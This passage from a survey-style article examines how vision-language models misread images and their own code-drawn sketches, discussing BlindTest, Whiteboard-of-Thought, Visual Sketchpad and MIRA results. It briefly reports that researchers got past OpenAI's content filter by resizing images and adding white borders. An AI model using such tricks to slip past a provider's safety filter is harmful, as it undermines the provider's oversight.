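They then trained the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks. The main VLMs in this study were unusually weak at using the encoder's output, because their makers had kept the language model frozen while training the projector. But Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose makers had also trained the encoder for use in the VLM, showed the same drop in performance from encoder to answer.

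Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used images closer to BlindTest's drawings in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a tiny VLM from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. During training, it learned to count characters in text up to 99 but saw boards with at most 49 black stones. It was always right on boards with up to 49 black stones, but its accuracy fell to zero from 50 on.

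A probe also trained only on boards with up to 49 stones classified whether each visual token contained a black stone. Summing its outputs gave essentially the right total even with 120 stones. The model could also judge whether the number of stones on a board, from 50 to 99, matched the number of characters in a list, with over 70% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. It apparently encoded some information about the quantity but couldn't produce the number.

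Unlike the BlindTest probes, this study also includes an intervention. When the researchers masked the features of one to five tokens that the probe had identified as black stones, the model's answer dropped by exactly the number masked. The model therefore used those features, which a probe alone cannot show. However, the researchers did this only on boards where the model already counted correctly. Each stone also filled exactly one patch, which a crossing in a plot will rarely do. Pang and colleagues report the same main failure in Qwen3-VL-32B on smaller boards, with minor errors in the earlier stages.

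Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure how many errors come from each side. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. Using a probe, they found the necessary evidence inside the language model in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

A probe can find evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing:

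share of errors with encoded evidence ≥ 1 − (rate of finding nothing in the original) / (rate of finding nothing after noise)

For LLaVA, a numerator of 15.6% and a denominator of about 69% give the reported bound of 77.5%. The bound for Qwen is 61.0%. The calculation assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly absent as when the object is noisy. Otherwise, the bound would be too high.

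They also increased the language model's attention to the object by giving the object's visual tokens more weight when processing the text. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the supposedly recoverable errors remained. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that improved accuracy in several model families without retraining, by highlighting the regions that the model's deeper layers already attend to.

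### The case against the encoder

Evidence that the encoder loses visual detail comes from unified models, where researchers can compare the features used to understand an image with those used to generate one. In *What Generation Knows*, Ru, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave six such models 2,084 pairs of images that differed in one small respect, such as an object's colour or position or the number of objects. The generation features responded more strongly to the change in every model and for every type of change, even after the researchers corrected for low-level differences between the images. The gap was smallest for changes in the number of objects.

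A capable language model could still make use of a weak response, so this alone doesn't show that the understanding features lack the detail. Ru and colleagues found stronger evidence by giving the language model access to the generation features and comparing it with a version fine-tuned on the same data without them. The extra features improved accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain over the five benchmarks was between 3.56 and 5.98 points, depending on the model. These gains suggest that the understanding features had not already supplied everything in usable form.

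Failed probes are also hard to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) warns that when a probe of averaged features does badly, the information may still be there in another form. Averaging can remove the local detail that a question requires.

The language model also does some of the visual processing. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that some visual features inside the language model performed better on all six probing tasks than the ones it received as input, so the language model had refined them. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) restricted how visual features could draw on their surroundings in three VLMs with CLIP-based encoders, and the language model largely made up for the loss.

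On balance, the language model seems to cause more of the errors in simple counts and in attributes of clearly visible objects. The encoder is more likely to be at fault when the answer depends on fine local detail or exact position.

### Extracting features before the question

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest late fusion as a cause of the errors, because an encoder that doesn't receive the question can't give extra weight to the gap between two circles. Their own probes are evidence against the strongest version of this idea. The encoders of Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision never received the question, yet their features contained the answer almost every time. Late fusion could matter more in a crowded picture, where general-purpose features may lack the capacity to hold every detail.

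The separation can continue inside the language model. Most VLMs place the visual tokens before the question, and each token can use information only from itself and the tokens before it. Veikherman and colleagues point out that the visual tokens therefore contain only information from the image at every layer. The question tokens can use that information, but the question can't change the visual tokens.

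For a model's own sketch, the order is usually reversed, because the question, the plan and the plotting code all come before the returned picture. The language model can then use that earlier text when it processes the sketch, though the encoder cannot. This could make a returned sketch somewhat easier to read than the same picture at the start of a prompt. A model that draws can also get around late fusion by tailoring the picture to the question, for instance by cropping the plot to the region where the lines meet.

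### Attaching features to the right object

A model may register a red line, a blue line and two slopes without keeping track of which slope belongs to which colour. Psychologists call the task of joining an object's features the binding problem. People who see a red circle and a green square under difficult conditions sometimes report a red square.

In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) attribute many VLM errors to binding failures, which they say occur because the models process the whole image largely in parallel instead of one object at a time. They drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four strips and told the model to scan them in order. The table gives percentage accuracy at counting without and with these changes. The synthetic scenes contain 10 to 20 target objects.

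| Images | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat synthetic scenes | 12.0 → 38.8 | 8.5 → 10.7 | 6.3 → 19.1 | 5.8 → 40.8 |
| 3D synthetic scenes | 15.0 → 31.0 | 17.3 → 22.0 | 14.0 → 36.4 | 8.5 → 26.7 |
| Natural images | 29.8 → 35.7 | 2.1 → 6.4 | 29.2 → 31.7 | 18.9 → 17.3 |

Izadi and colleagues report that instructions alone were not enough, so the lines themselves seem to matter. But Qwen's improvement on the flat scenes has an odd pattern. With the lines, it was right 45% of the time for 12 objects, 59% for 16 and 77% for 20, but only 13% for 14 and 10% for 18. There are four strips, and 12, 16 and 20 are all multiples of four, so Qwen may have been assigning the same number of objects to each strip instead of counting them. GPT-4o shows no such pattern, so its gains are better evidence that dividing the picture helps.

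Studies of the models' internals give more direct evidence for binding. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs keep objects apart with a kind of spatial index, which marks where an object is regardless of what it looks like, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the main signal about the objects' order comes from the encoder and a secondary one from the language model. Amplifying these signals corrected binding failures on natural images. Binding errors therefore can't be attributed entirely to either the encoder or the language model.

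Binding is a less convincing explanation for the two-line task. The BlindTest probes succeeded with a single average over all patches, which discards much of the information about where each feature belongs. Counting crossings apparently doesn't require that information, unlike tracing one of several coloured paths across a map.

### Answering from expectation

Gemini 1.5 Pro's tendency to report five circles suggests that a familiar picture can override the one on the canvas. Fu and colleagues found a more general form of this in VLMs that distributed their answers across the options in much the same way whether they received the real photographs or a blank image. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models on altered versions of classic visual illusions and found that many gave the same answer even when the change should have reversed it.

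*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tested models on which object is closer and found that they all scored around chance and were more sensitive to changes in the wording than in the picture. Specific parts of the model may be responsible for such results. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Lietzow and colleagues that located attention heads, small components of the language model, through which prior expectations override vision.

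Names also appear to matter. A triangle is easy to label, but few people have a word for the exact way two bent lines cross. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models match shapes much better when the shapes have names, although probes found enough information to match both named and unnamed shapes. Teaching a model arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. Training it directly on the matching task worked even better, and apparently taught it to compare the shapes without using words.

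When a model reads its own sketch, its earlier text is another source of expectations about the image. For example, it may have written in its plan that the lines should meet once, and that sentence is still in the context when the model receives the plot.

### What should help with a model's own sketch

Each explanation predicts a different response to changes in the drawing or the model.

| If the cause is that... | Larger, better-spaced drawing | Added reference lines | Retraining only the language model |
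|---|---|---|---|
| the encoder misses the detail | should help | little effect | little effect |
| the language model can't use the detail | helps if the result looks more like its training images | little effect | should help most |
| the encoder doesn't know the question | helps if it enlarges the relevant part | helps if they mark the relevant part | helps only with details the encoder kept |
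| the model confuses objects' features | helps if fewer objects share a region | should help | may help |
| expectation overrides the picture | little effect if the layout stays familiar | little effect | helps if training includes exceptions |

The evidence that reference lines help is mixed. They helped in Izadi and colleagues' synthetic scenes, but gridlines made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 transcribed filled squares. On a plot of two functions, gridlines could hurt, because each one adds crossings that the model must ignore.

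Retraining the language model is better supported, since it worked for Fu and colleagues on the matching tasks. But if the encoder never captured a crossing, retraining can't restore it, though redrawing the plot at a larger scale might.

With an open model, researchers could test this by training a probe on similar plots and running it on the sketches the model draws. If the probe finds two crossings in a plot where the model's answer is one, the encoder probably preserved the detail. If the probe fails too, a larger drawing is the easier fix to try first.

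## Whiteboard-of-Thought: correct drawings misread by the model that made them

BlindTest and the probing studies tested models on pictures that researchers supplied. In the 2024 experiment Whiteboard-of-Thought, Menon and colleagues had a model read its own drawings, then checked its wrong answers on one task to see whether it had drawn the picture wrong or misread it. For three quarters of those wrong answers, the researchers could easily read the drawing. The experiment is the most direct early measurement of a model misreading its own correct sketches.

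### From the question to the picture and back

The researchers introduce the method with a riddle about a lowercase letter made of a circle and a vertical line that touches the circle's right side and goes down. The answer is "q", but GPT-4o answered "b" when it reasoned in text. With some randomness in its output, it picked among "b", "d", "p" and "q", which all have a circle and a line. When the researchers had it draw, GPT-4o wrote a short Turtle program for the circle and the line, received the picture and answered "q".

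For each question in the experiment, GPT-4o writes Matplotlib or Turtle code, the researchers' software runs it, and GPT-4o answers from the resulting picture in a new query. The model gets no solved examples or extra training.

However, the prompts steer GPT-4o considerably. The model often answered immediately, in many cases as if it had already seen a picture that nobody had sent, so the researchers told it not to answer before considering the visualization. For some tasks, they also fixed the size of the figure and reminded the model how to specify colours. These reminders prevented common coding errors, so the code would presumably have failed more often without them.

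OpenAI's content filter flagged many of the drawings as inappropriate, especially pixelated ones that reached the edge of the image. The researchers got around this by resizing every picture and adding a white border.

### Pictures made of typed characters

Three of the tasks use ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. A row of equals signs, for example, can serve as a horizontal line. People recognise the shape by sight, but a language model receives the characters as a sequence of text tokens. Menon and colleagues compare this to hearing someone read the picture aloud.

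The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. In one, the model names a handwritten digit taken from the MNIST dataset and converted to text. In another, it reads a word written in large decorative letters. In the third, it gives the pronunciation of a kanji, a Japanese character. The researchers randomly selected 250 questions for each task, checked by hand that they were answerable and removed any multiple-choice options. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

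| Method | Digits | Words | Kanji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.6 | 24.8 | 1.1 |
| Reasoning in text | 21.6 | 27.2 | 1.1 |
| Drawing | 66.0 | 66.4 | 73.8 |

(A score of 1.1% is impossible with exactly 250 questions, so the kanji set was probably a different size.)

Drawing helped enormously on all three tasks, but the average for words hides large differences between the five styles of lettering.

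| Style | What the letters consist of | Reasoning in text | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D | asterisks, with slashes as shadows | 0.0 | 92.1 |
| Basic | assorted letters, digits and symbols | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Bubble | the word's ordinary letters, each in a small bubble | 100.0 | 42.1 |
| Doh | large letters built from copies of themselves | 62.5 | 89.6 |
| Dot matrix | rows of brackets and underscores | 0.0 | 11.8 |

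Text reasoning worked only when the word could be read from the characters themselves. In the Bubble style, the model can copy out the letters, and it was always right when it reasoned in text but made mistakes when it had to draw them first.

The Bubble words also suggest how much GPT-4o relied on its pictures. The main runs left out the earlier exchange. Menon and colleagues also tried keeping it in the context, including the original text and the plotting code, and report results within 1% of the main ones. All the text-only successes came from Bubble and Doh words, so we can work out from the scores that 38 of the 250 words were in the Bubble style. GPT-4o misread its drawings of 22 of these. With the original text back in its context, it could have got all 22 right, which would have raised its word score by almost nine points. If the comparison covered the word task and no losses elsewhere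 cancelled the gain, GPT-4o must have kept following the picture even when the text was a better source.

### The same words without the redrawing

To test whether GPT-4o only needed to see the ASCII art as an image, without writing its own code, the researchers rendered the text of the word task directly as images. GPT-4o scored 22.0% on these images, slightly below the 24.8% it scored when answering directly from the text.

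The Whiteboard-of-Thought paper reports two common kinds of mistake. GPT-4o sometimes read the small characters instead of the large letters they formed. It also gave many answers related to technology, such as "hello world" and "Google", perhaps because ASCII art often appears alongside such words online.

GPT-4o's own code could avoid the small characters altogether. In one program that the researchers published, it replaced every dot with a white square, every asterisk with a black one and every slash with a grey one. The arrangement stayed the same, but there was no longer any small text to read. A person could read many of the direct renderings too, so a good part of the difference between 22.0% and 66.4% probably comes from reading errors that better drawing prevents. (Not all of it does, since the researchers note that careful redrawing makes the 3D style more legible for people as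 well.)

Later work partly supports their explanation. *Text Speaks Louder than Vision* (2025) also uses ASCII art to reveal textual biases in VLMs. But direct rendering can help. In *ASCIIBench* (2025), models classified ASCII art more accurately from images alone than from text, or from text and images together. The 22.0% result may be particular to GPT-4o or to art that spells out words, where a model may read the small letters instead of the large ones they form.

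### Sorting the digit errors

Menon and colleagues sorted the errors only for the digit task. If no picture appeared, for instance because the program crashed, they recorded a code failure. Otherwise, they judged whether they could easily get the correct answer from the picture. They attribute 75% of the errors to visual perception, 21% to poor drawings and 4% to code failures.

These percentages are shares of the wrong answers. GPT-4o was wrong on 34% of the questions, so it made reading errors on 0.75 × 34% = 25.5% of all questions. The last column gives the whole numbers of questions that fit the percentages.

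| Outcome | Share of errors (%) | Share of all questions (%) | Questions out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | – | 66.0 | 165 |
| Reading error | 75 | 25.5 | 64 |
| Poor drawing | 21 | 7.1 | 18 |
| Code failure | 4 | 1.4 | 3 |

To find out how often GPT-4o read a usable drawing correctly, one can leave out the poor drawings and the code failures:

usable drawings = 66.0 + 25.5 = 91.5

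reading rate = 66.0 / 91.5 ≈ 72%

GPT-4o therefore drew a usable picture for more than nine questions in ten, then misread more than a quarter of those pictures.

This calculation assumes that every correct answer came from a usable drawing, which nobody checked. If 20 of the 165 correct answers came from drawings that a person could not read, the reading rate would be 145 out of 209, or 69%. Probably fewer than 20 did, because GPT-4o had little information besides the picture, and a blind guess among ten digits is right one time in ten.

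The sorting is a bigger concern because the researchers were judging drawings made with their own method, and their criterion suggests that they knew the correct digit when they looked. A smudged shape looks more like a 7 to someone who knows it should be one. They don't report using a second judge. They also marked an answer wrong if their software couldn't convert it to a whole number, so if GPT-4o drew a good picture but gave its answer in the wrong format, that would presumably have counted as a perception error. If 20 of the 64 reading errors were really poor drawings, the reading rate would be 165 out of 209, or 79%, and reading errors would still outnumber poor drawings by 44 to 38.

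The main finding holds even with a fair amount of misjudgement, but the 72% figure is only a rough estimate. With 229 usable drawings, chance alone could shift it by about six points in either direction. The result also comes from one task and one model, which answered each question once. There is no similar breakdown for words or kanji, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o failed on the dot-matrix words because it drew them badly or because it read them badly.

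### The original digits

The researchers also estimated how much reading contributed to the errors by showing GPT-4o the real MNIST images that the text digits came from. It identified 80.8% of them correctly, which they treat as an upper bound on its accuracy if it drew every digit perfectly. On this estimate, 19.2 of the 34 points that GPT-4o lost, or 56%, would remain even with perfect drawings. That is lower than the 75% from the sorting, but reading is the largest source of error by both methods.

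The score of 80.8% is poor in itself. MNIST has long been a beginner's exercise in computer vision, and small networks trained on it make very few mistakes.

GPT-4o may have read its own drawings less accurately than the originals, but comparing the 72% with the 80.8% doesn't establish this because the two figures measure different things. The 80.8% covers the original images without any sorting for legibility, so it includes digits that people might find hard to read. The 72% leaves out failed questions whose drawings the researchers judged hard to read, so it depends on their judgement. The originals are also small grey images of handwriting, while GPT-4o's versions are reconstructed from a grid of characters, in whatever colours its code assigned.

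Counting every drawing that rendered avoids relying on the researchers' judgement. GPT-4o answered correctly for 165 of about 247 such drawings, or 67%. That is about 14 points below 80.8%, but the difference includes the effect of the bad drawings.

### When drawing made the answers worse

Menon and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on 500 navigation questions from Yamada and colleagues. Each question describes a walk on a map and names the objects along the way. The walk ends at a place visited earlier, and the model has to name the object there.

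In one example, the map consists of hexagonal tiles and the walk follows their edges. It starts at a soup bowl, goes down and to the right to a Chihuahua, then straight down to a dome. The remaining six steps go down-left, down, down-right, up-right, up and up-left. With a step length of 1, the sideways and vertical movements in these six steps add up to

- sideways: −√3/2 + 0 + √3/2 + √3/2 + 0 − √3/2 = 0
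- vertically: −1/2 − 1 − 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1/2 = 0

The walk has gone once around a tile and returned to the dome, which is obvious in a drawing. In text, the model has to keep track of fractions and square roots, whereas on a square grid each step only changes one coordinate by 1.

There were 100 questions for each of five kinds of map. The rhombus is a square grid turned by 45 degrees.

| Map | Direct answer (%) | Reasoning in text (%) | Drawing (%) |
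|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Hexagon | 3 | 8 | 61 |
| Triangle | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| Square | 68 | 98 | 50 |
| Rhombus | 63 | 51 | 52 |
| Average | 33 | 42 | 52 |

Drawing raised accuracy on hexagons from 8% with text reasoning to 61%, but lowered it on squares from 98% to 50%. On rhombuses, drawing did about as well as text reasoning but worse than answering directly.

Misreading may have contributed to the fall on squares, but nobody categorized those errors. The route is unlikely to have been wrong often, because GPT-4o followed the same directions almost perfectly in text and a square grid is the easiest of the five maps to program. Unclear labels are a more likely problem. According to Menon and colleagues, the drawing was often correct but had overlapping text, for example when the model wrote "Final Position" on top of the object's name. They therefore told it to mark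 the final position with a red dot and no text. But that position already had a label from the earlier visit, so the dot and the label may still have overlapped. If a person couldn't read the name either, this would be a drawing error.

Even when the drawing was clear, GPT-4o still had to match the red dot with the right label. BlindTest's circled-letter task is similar, and models often named the letter next to the circled one. GPT-4o could easily have made the same kind of mistake on a map. The published scores don't show how many of the 50 wrong answers such mistakes explain.

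With drawing, GPT-4o scored between 41% and 61% on all five maps, and its 50% on squares was close to the average, so the fall on squares doesn't mean that it reads square maps especially badly. Squares stand out because text reasoning scored 98% on them. The researchers repeat Yamada and colleagues' suggestions that a square grid is easy to express as coordinates and that the Internet contains more text about such grids, including tables and city maps. Poor reading could help explain why accuracy with drawing was only around 50%, but the drop was also large because the researchers had the model draw when it had a nearly perfect method without drawing.

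### Code-drawn sketches since 2024

No one seems to have published a repeat of the digit experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. Some newer models read simple drawings far better than GPT-4o, so the 72% figure doesn't show how well current models would perform. More recent studies of code-drawn sketches mostly concern geometry, where the model has to read an existing diagram before adding to it.

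*Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest later error analysis. It uses 600 geometry problems that require extra lines. One of the models tested, CodePlot-CoT-32B, writes plotting code and receives the picture, much as GPT-4o did. Dong and colleagues scored several stages of its solutions and compared the solutions that reached wrong answers with those that reached right ones.

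| Stage | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No error in describing the original diagram | 87.3 | 97.9 |
| Quality of the new drawing | 43.5 | 57.7 |
| Use of the new drawing in the argument | 83.3 | 91.5 |
| No error in the reasoning | 15.0 | 68.5 |

The top row, which Dong and colleagues call "perception", covers only the original diagram. None of the scores separately measures how often the model misreads its own drawing. If CodePlot-CoT misread a line it had just added, the mistake would probably lower the score for using the drawing or for reasoning. The table therefore can't show whether the 75% that Menon and colleagues found has gone up or down.

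It does show that geometry errors differ from digit errors. Some 85% of the wrong solutions contained a reasoning error, whereas naming a digit takes hardly any reasoning. The drawings were also much worse than GPT-4o's digits. Even the solutions with right answers scored only 57.7% for drawing quality, so a right answer is weak evidence of a good drawing. This casts some doubt on the assumption behind the 72%, but less for digits, because GPT-4o had only its own picture to work from, while a model solving a geometry problem can ignore a bad sketch and use the original diagram.

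Another reason for the poor drawings may be that a model has to work out a geometry diagram's points and lines from an image, whereas GPT-4o could copy the text-art digit's characters into its code one by one. In *Learning Where Outcomes Change* (2026), open models answered geometry questions from code that described the diagram, without seeing the diagram. They scored between 11.7 and 16.6 points lower with code they had written than with code from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They may have lost some of those points by misreading the original diagram and some by translating it badly into code, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

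A more capable model doesn't necessarily gain much from drawing. When Dong and colleagues paired Qwen3-VL-8B with a separate image editor that carried out its drawing instructions, the model's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 36.0%. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 71.6% with an image editor. These systems edited pixels instead of writing plotting code, so the results are only a rough guide to how models would do when drawing with code.

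Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, come closer to measuring what the returned picture contributes. They trained three small models to add lines to geometry diagrams by writing SVG, a text format for drawings that states the coordinates of every shape. They then compared the full method with a version in which the model wrote the SVG but answered without receiving the returned picture. The table gives percentage scores, weighted so that later parts of a question count more.

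| Model | No SVG | SVG without the picture | SVG with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 10.7 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 20.2 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| InternVL3 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 26.2 |

For LLaVA-Next, nearly all the improvement came before it received any picture. For the other two models, the picture accounted for about half of it. Part of the benefit of drawing can therefore come from writing down coordinates, which stay in the context as a record of the drawing.

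Chen and colleagues attribute LLaVA-Next's small gain from the picture to its limited ability to handle several images, which would be a reading problem. But the model could also get the same scores if it read the picture well and the picture added no information beyond the code it had already written.

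## Visual Sketchpad and MIRA: reading a correct sketch supplied by someone else

Menon and colleagues attributed 75% of GPT-4o's digit errors to misreading, but they had to judge each drawing by eye. Researchers can avoid much of that judgement by supplying the model with a correct, clear sketch made by people or by another model. Drawing errors then can't explain the model's wrong answers, so it must have misread the sketch, reasoned badly about it or not used it.

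A supplied sketch also saves the model from having to decide what to draw, which can be the hardest part of a problem. So accuracy may improve because the model would not have attempted that sketch on its own, not necessarily because it would have drawn it badly.

### GPT-4o's tools and errors in Visual Sketchpad

Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of drawing functions and their descriptions. For mathematical problems, it wrote Python code to plot functions or draw networks or a chess board. For photographs, it could call separate vision models. One draws numbered boxes around objects that match a description, another covers regions with numbered, coloured masks, and a third maps how far away everything is.

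The researchers then showed GPT-4o's full plans for 10 problems from each of seven vision tasks to two people, who judged the plans valid in 92.8% of instances. Most errors came from the vision tools, which might fail to detect an object, and from mistakes on simple visual questions.

If a tool misses a cup, the picture it returns has no box around that cup. This is a drawing error, even though GPT-4o did not draw the boxes. A mistake on a simple visual question is more likely to be a reading error. Hu and colleagues don't report how many errors came from each source, so their analysis can't be compared with the 75% for digits.

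The researchers also tested SoM, a method that automatically adds numbered masks to an image. GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about small items fell from 66.0% to 49.0% when it received only the masked image, but was 68.1% when it received the original as well. They suggest that the marks confused the model, though masks can also hide small items. Either way, supplying a sketch alongside the original image is safer than replacing the image with it.

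### GPT-4o's final sketches, read by LLaVA

Hu and colleagues also gave the picture from GPT-4o's last drawing step to two open models, LLaVA-NeXT-13B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy without and with sketches, including GPT-4o's accuracy with its own.

| Task | LLaVA-NeXT-13B | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 11.1 → 22.2 | 26.1 → 28.3 | 62.5 → 66.7 |
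| Maximum flow | 7.8 → 10.2 | 0.8 → 14.1 | 25.0 → 66.3 |
| Convexity | 50.4 → 50.0 | 81.6 → 87.1 | 87.2 → 94.9 |
| Chess winner | 5.8 → 36.7 | 49.0 → 49.4 | 61.1 → 64.6 |

The convexity task is the most informative about how well a model reads a sketch. The model must decide whether a function is convex, curving upwards like a bowl, or concave, curving downwards like an arch. With a plot, this takes almost no reasoning. GPT-4o was right 94.9% of the time, so most of its plots were probably good, yet the 13B model did no better than guessing with them. It may have misread the curves, or it may not have known which shape is called convex. Asking it whether each curve opens upwards or downwards would distinguish these explanations.

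The 13B model's largest gain was on chess, from 5.8% to 36.7%, but there are three possible answers (White wins, Black wins or a draw), so the higher score is close to guessing. The lower score is so far below guessing that the model may often have failed to give a usable answer, and the picture may only have prompted it to give one.

Maximum flow is the largest amount that can pass through a network when each link has a limited capacity. A model given a perfect drawing still has to calculate the flow, so a low score is weak evidence that it misread the drawing. GPT-4o drew the networks with a Python library that can also compute maximum flow, so its own improvement may not have come entirely from the drawings.

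Hu and colleagues call these "oracle" sketches but don't mention checking them for errors. GPT-4o got about a third of the geometry and maximum-flow problems wrong even with its sketches, and some of those sketches may have been incorrect. Some of LLaVA's mistakes could therefore be due to errors in the sketches.

### MIRA's annotated images

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, made the supplied sketches part of a benchmark, MIRA. It has 546 problems of 20 types, covering geometry, physics, puzzles and changes such as rolling a die or folding paper. The researchers wrote some problems by hand and generated others with Python scripts. They also made 936 intermediate images, and reviewers cross-checked the problems and images.

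They tested each model in three conditions:

- Direct: the model receives the image and question, and the prompt tells it to give the final answer.
- Text reasoning: the input is the same, but the prompt tells the model to reason step by step first.
- Supplied images: the model also receives the intermediate images, and the prompt tells it to continue the reasoning from them.

One geometry problem shows two sets of dots, red and blue. The model has to find the convex hull of each set, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains all its dots. It then has to locate the region where the hulls overlap and count the red dots in it.

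Every red dot is already inside the red hull, so a red dot is in the overlap whenever it is also inside the blue hull. To check this by calculation, one goes anticlockwise around the blue hull. For each edge from corner A to corner B, and a red dot P, one computes

(B_x − A_x)(P_y − A_y) − (B_y − A_y)(P_x − A_x)

A positive result means P is to the left of the edge. If P is to the left of every edge, it is inside the hull. But the model starts with a picture, so it first has to estimate the coordinates and work out which blue dots are the corners.

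The supplied image has both hulls drawn by hand. The model still has to find the overlap, decide which side of a line each nearby dot is on, and count. In Zhou and colleagues' example, GPT-5 reasoned vaguely about imagined shapes when it had only text, but correctly counted four red dots when it had the supplied image.

That success was not typical. On all the convex-hull problems, GPT-5 scored 16.7% in the direct condition and 20.0% with supplied images, consistent with five and six correct answers out of 30. The best model with supplied images, ByteDance's Seed1.6 Vision Pro, scored 40.0%, up from 10.0% in the direct condition. Many of the remaining errors are probably misreadings, since the problems require so little reasoning once the hulls are drawn, but the researchers did not classify them.

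### Accuracy with supplied images

The table gives overall accuracy in per cent for nine of the 20 models.

| Model | Direct | Text reasoning | Supplied images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.7 | 12.9 | 23.2 |
| o3 | 16.4 | 14.1 | 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 12.2 | 13.3 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| GLM 4.5V | 13.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 |
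| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.1 | 11.5 | 16.2 |
| BAGEL | 7.5 | 4.7 | 8.8 |

Zhou and colleagues report an average relative gain of 33.7% from the supplied images. Average accuracy over all 20 models rose from 12.2% to 16.3%, so the models still got about five out of six problems wrong.

Much of the improvement was in physics, where the closed models' average rose from 20.6% to 40.0%. For puzzles, it rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%. On one physics task, predicting which of six pockets a billiard ball will enter, o3 rose from 9.5% to 90.5%. The supplied image presumably shows the ball's path, so the model only has to find where the path ends. The result is good evidence that o3 can follow a simple drawn path, but not that it can work out the bounces.

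Supplied images sometimes lowered accuracy. On problems about the net force on an electric charge, GPT-5-mini scored 71.4% in the direct condition and 14.3% with supplied images, which fits a drop from 15 to 3 correct answers out of 21. If the images show several force arrows, the model may have reported the wrong one.

Newer models do better on MIRA even without supplied images. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 33.3% on a subset of MIRA without tools and 37.2% with them. Both scores are higher than GPT-5's 25.9% with supplied images, but the comparison is rough because the sets of problems differ. No 2026 scores with MIRA's supplied images seem to be available, so it is unclear how often a current model fails when given the correct sketch.

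### Separating misreading from faulty reasoning

An improvement with a supplied sketch is evidence that the model got something useful from it. The errors that remain are harder to interpret. Let r be the share of sketches from which the model correctly reads everything it needs, q its accuracy after a correct reading, and g its accuracy after a misreading. Then

accuracy = r × q + (1 − r) × g

If g is zero, GPT-5's 25.9% could mean that it read every sketch correctly but reasoned correctly about only 26% of them, that it read only 26% correctly but never made a reasoning error, or that it succeeded about 51% of the time at each stage.

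Supplied images helped GPT-5 on one of MIRA's dice tasks but not on another. In both tasks, a die rolls along a path, and the published examples come with four intermediate images. GPT-5's accuracy at naming the number on top at the end rose from 30.8% to 92.3% with the images. When the task was to add up the numbers on the bottom face at each step, it scored only about 8% with the images, slightly worse than without them.

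The bottom face is hidden, but opposite faces of a standard die add up to 7. If the top faces after four rolls are 3, 5, 1 and 4, the bottom faces are 4, 2, 6 and 3, and the answer is their sum, 15. Suppose the images are equally clear in both tasks, and GPT-5 could read each of the four top faces as reliably as it read the final one in the first task. If its mistakes were independent, it would read all four correctly 0.923⁴ ≈ 73% of the time, so misreading the top faces would explain only a small part of the failure. GPT-5 may instead have added the wrong faces or counted the starting position as a step.

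Researchers could replace this guesswork with two measurements, much as Liu did for lattices in *Seeing vs. Counting*. They could estimate r by asking the model only for the top number in each image, and q by giving it those numbers as text and asking the original question.

*StateSight* (2026) offers a practical way to take the first measurement on many problems. It generates its intermediate images from the data that define each problem, so a program can check what the model reports about every image. Neither measurement would show whether the model used the sketch in its original answer. To test that, researchers have to withhold or corrupt the sketch, as in *See2Think* (2026).

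Zhou and colleagues tried replacing the images with more detailed text prompts. These raised the closed models' average by 1.4 points over ordinary text reasoning, compared with 4.7 points for the images. But the prompts only described how to solve each type of problem, such as by mirroring a clock face first, while the images showed the result of that step for the particular problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the models would have done as well with the same result in words.

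A fairer comparison of text and pictures comes from Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *MentisOculi*. One of their tasks is Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park. The researchers wrote out the exact position, size and orientation of every car. With this description, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture, but with the picture they did much worse. They could evidently plan the moves, so their main difficulty was in extracting the positions from the picture or keeping track of them. (The text replaced the original puzzle image, not an intermediate sketch.)

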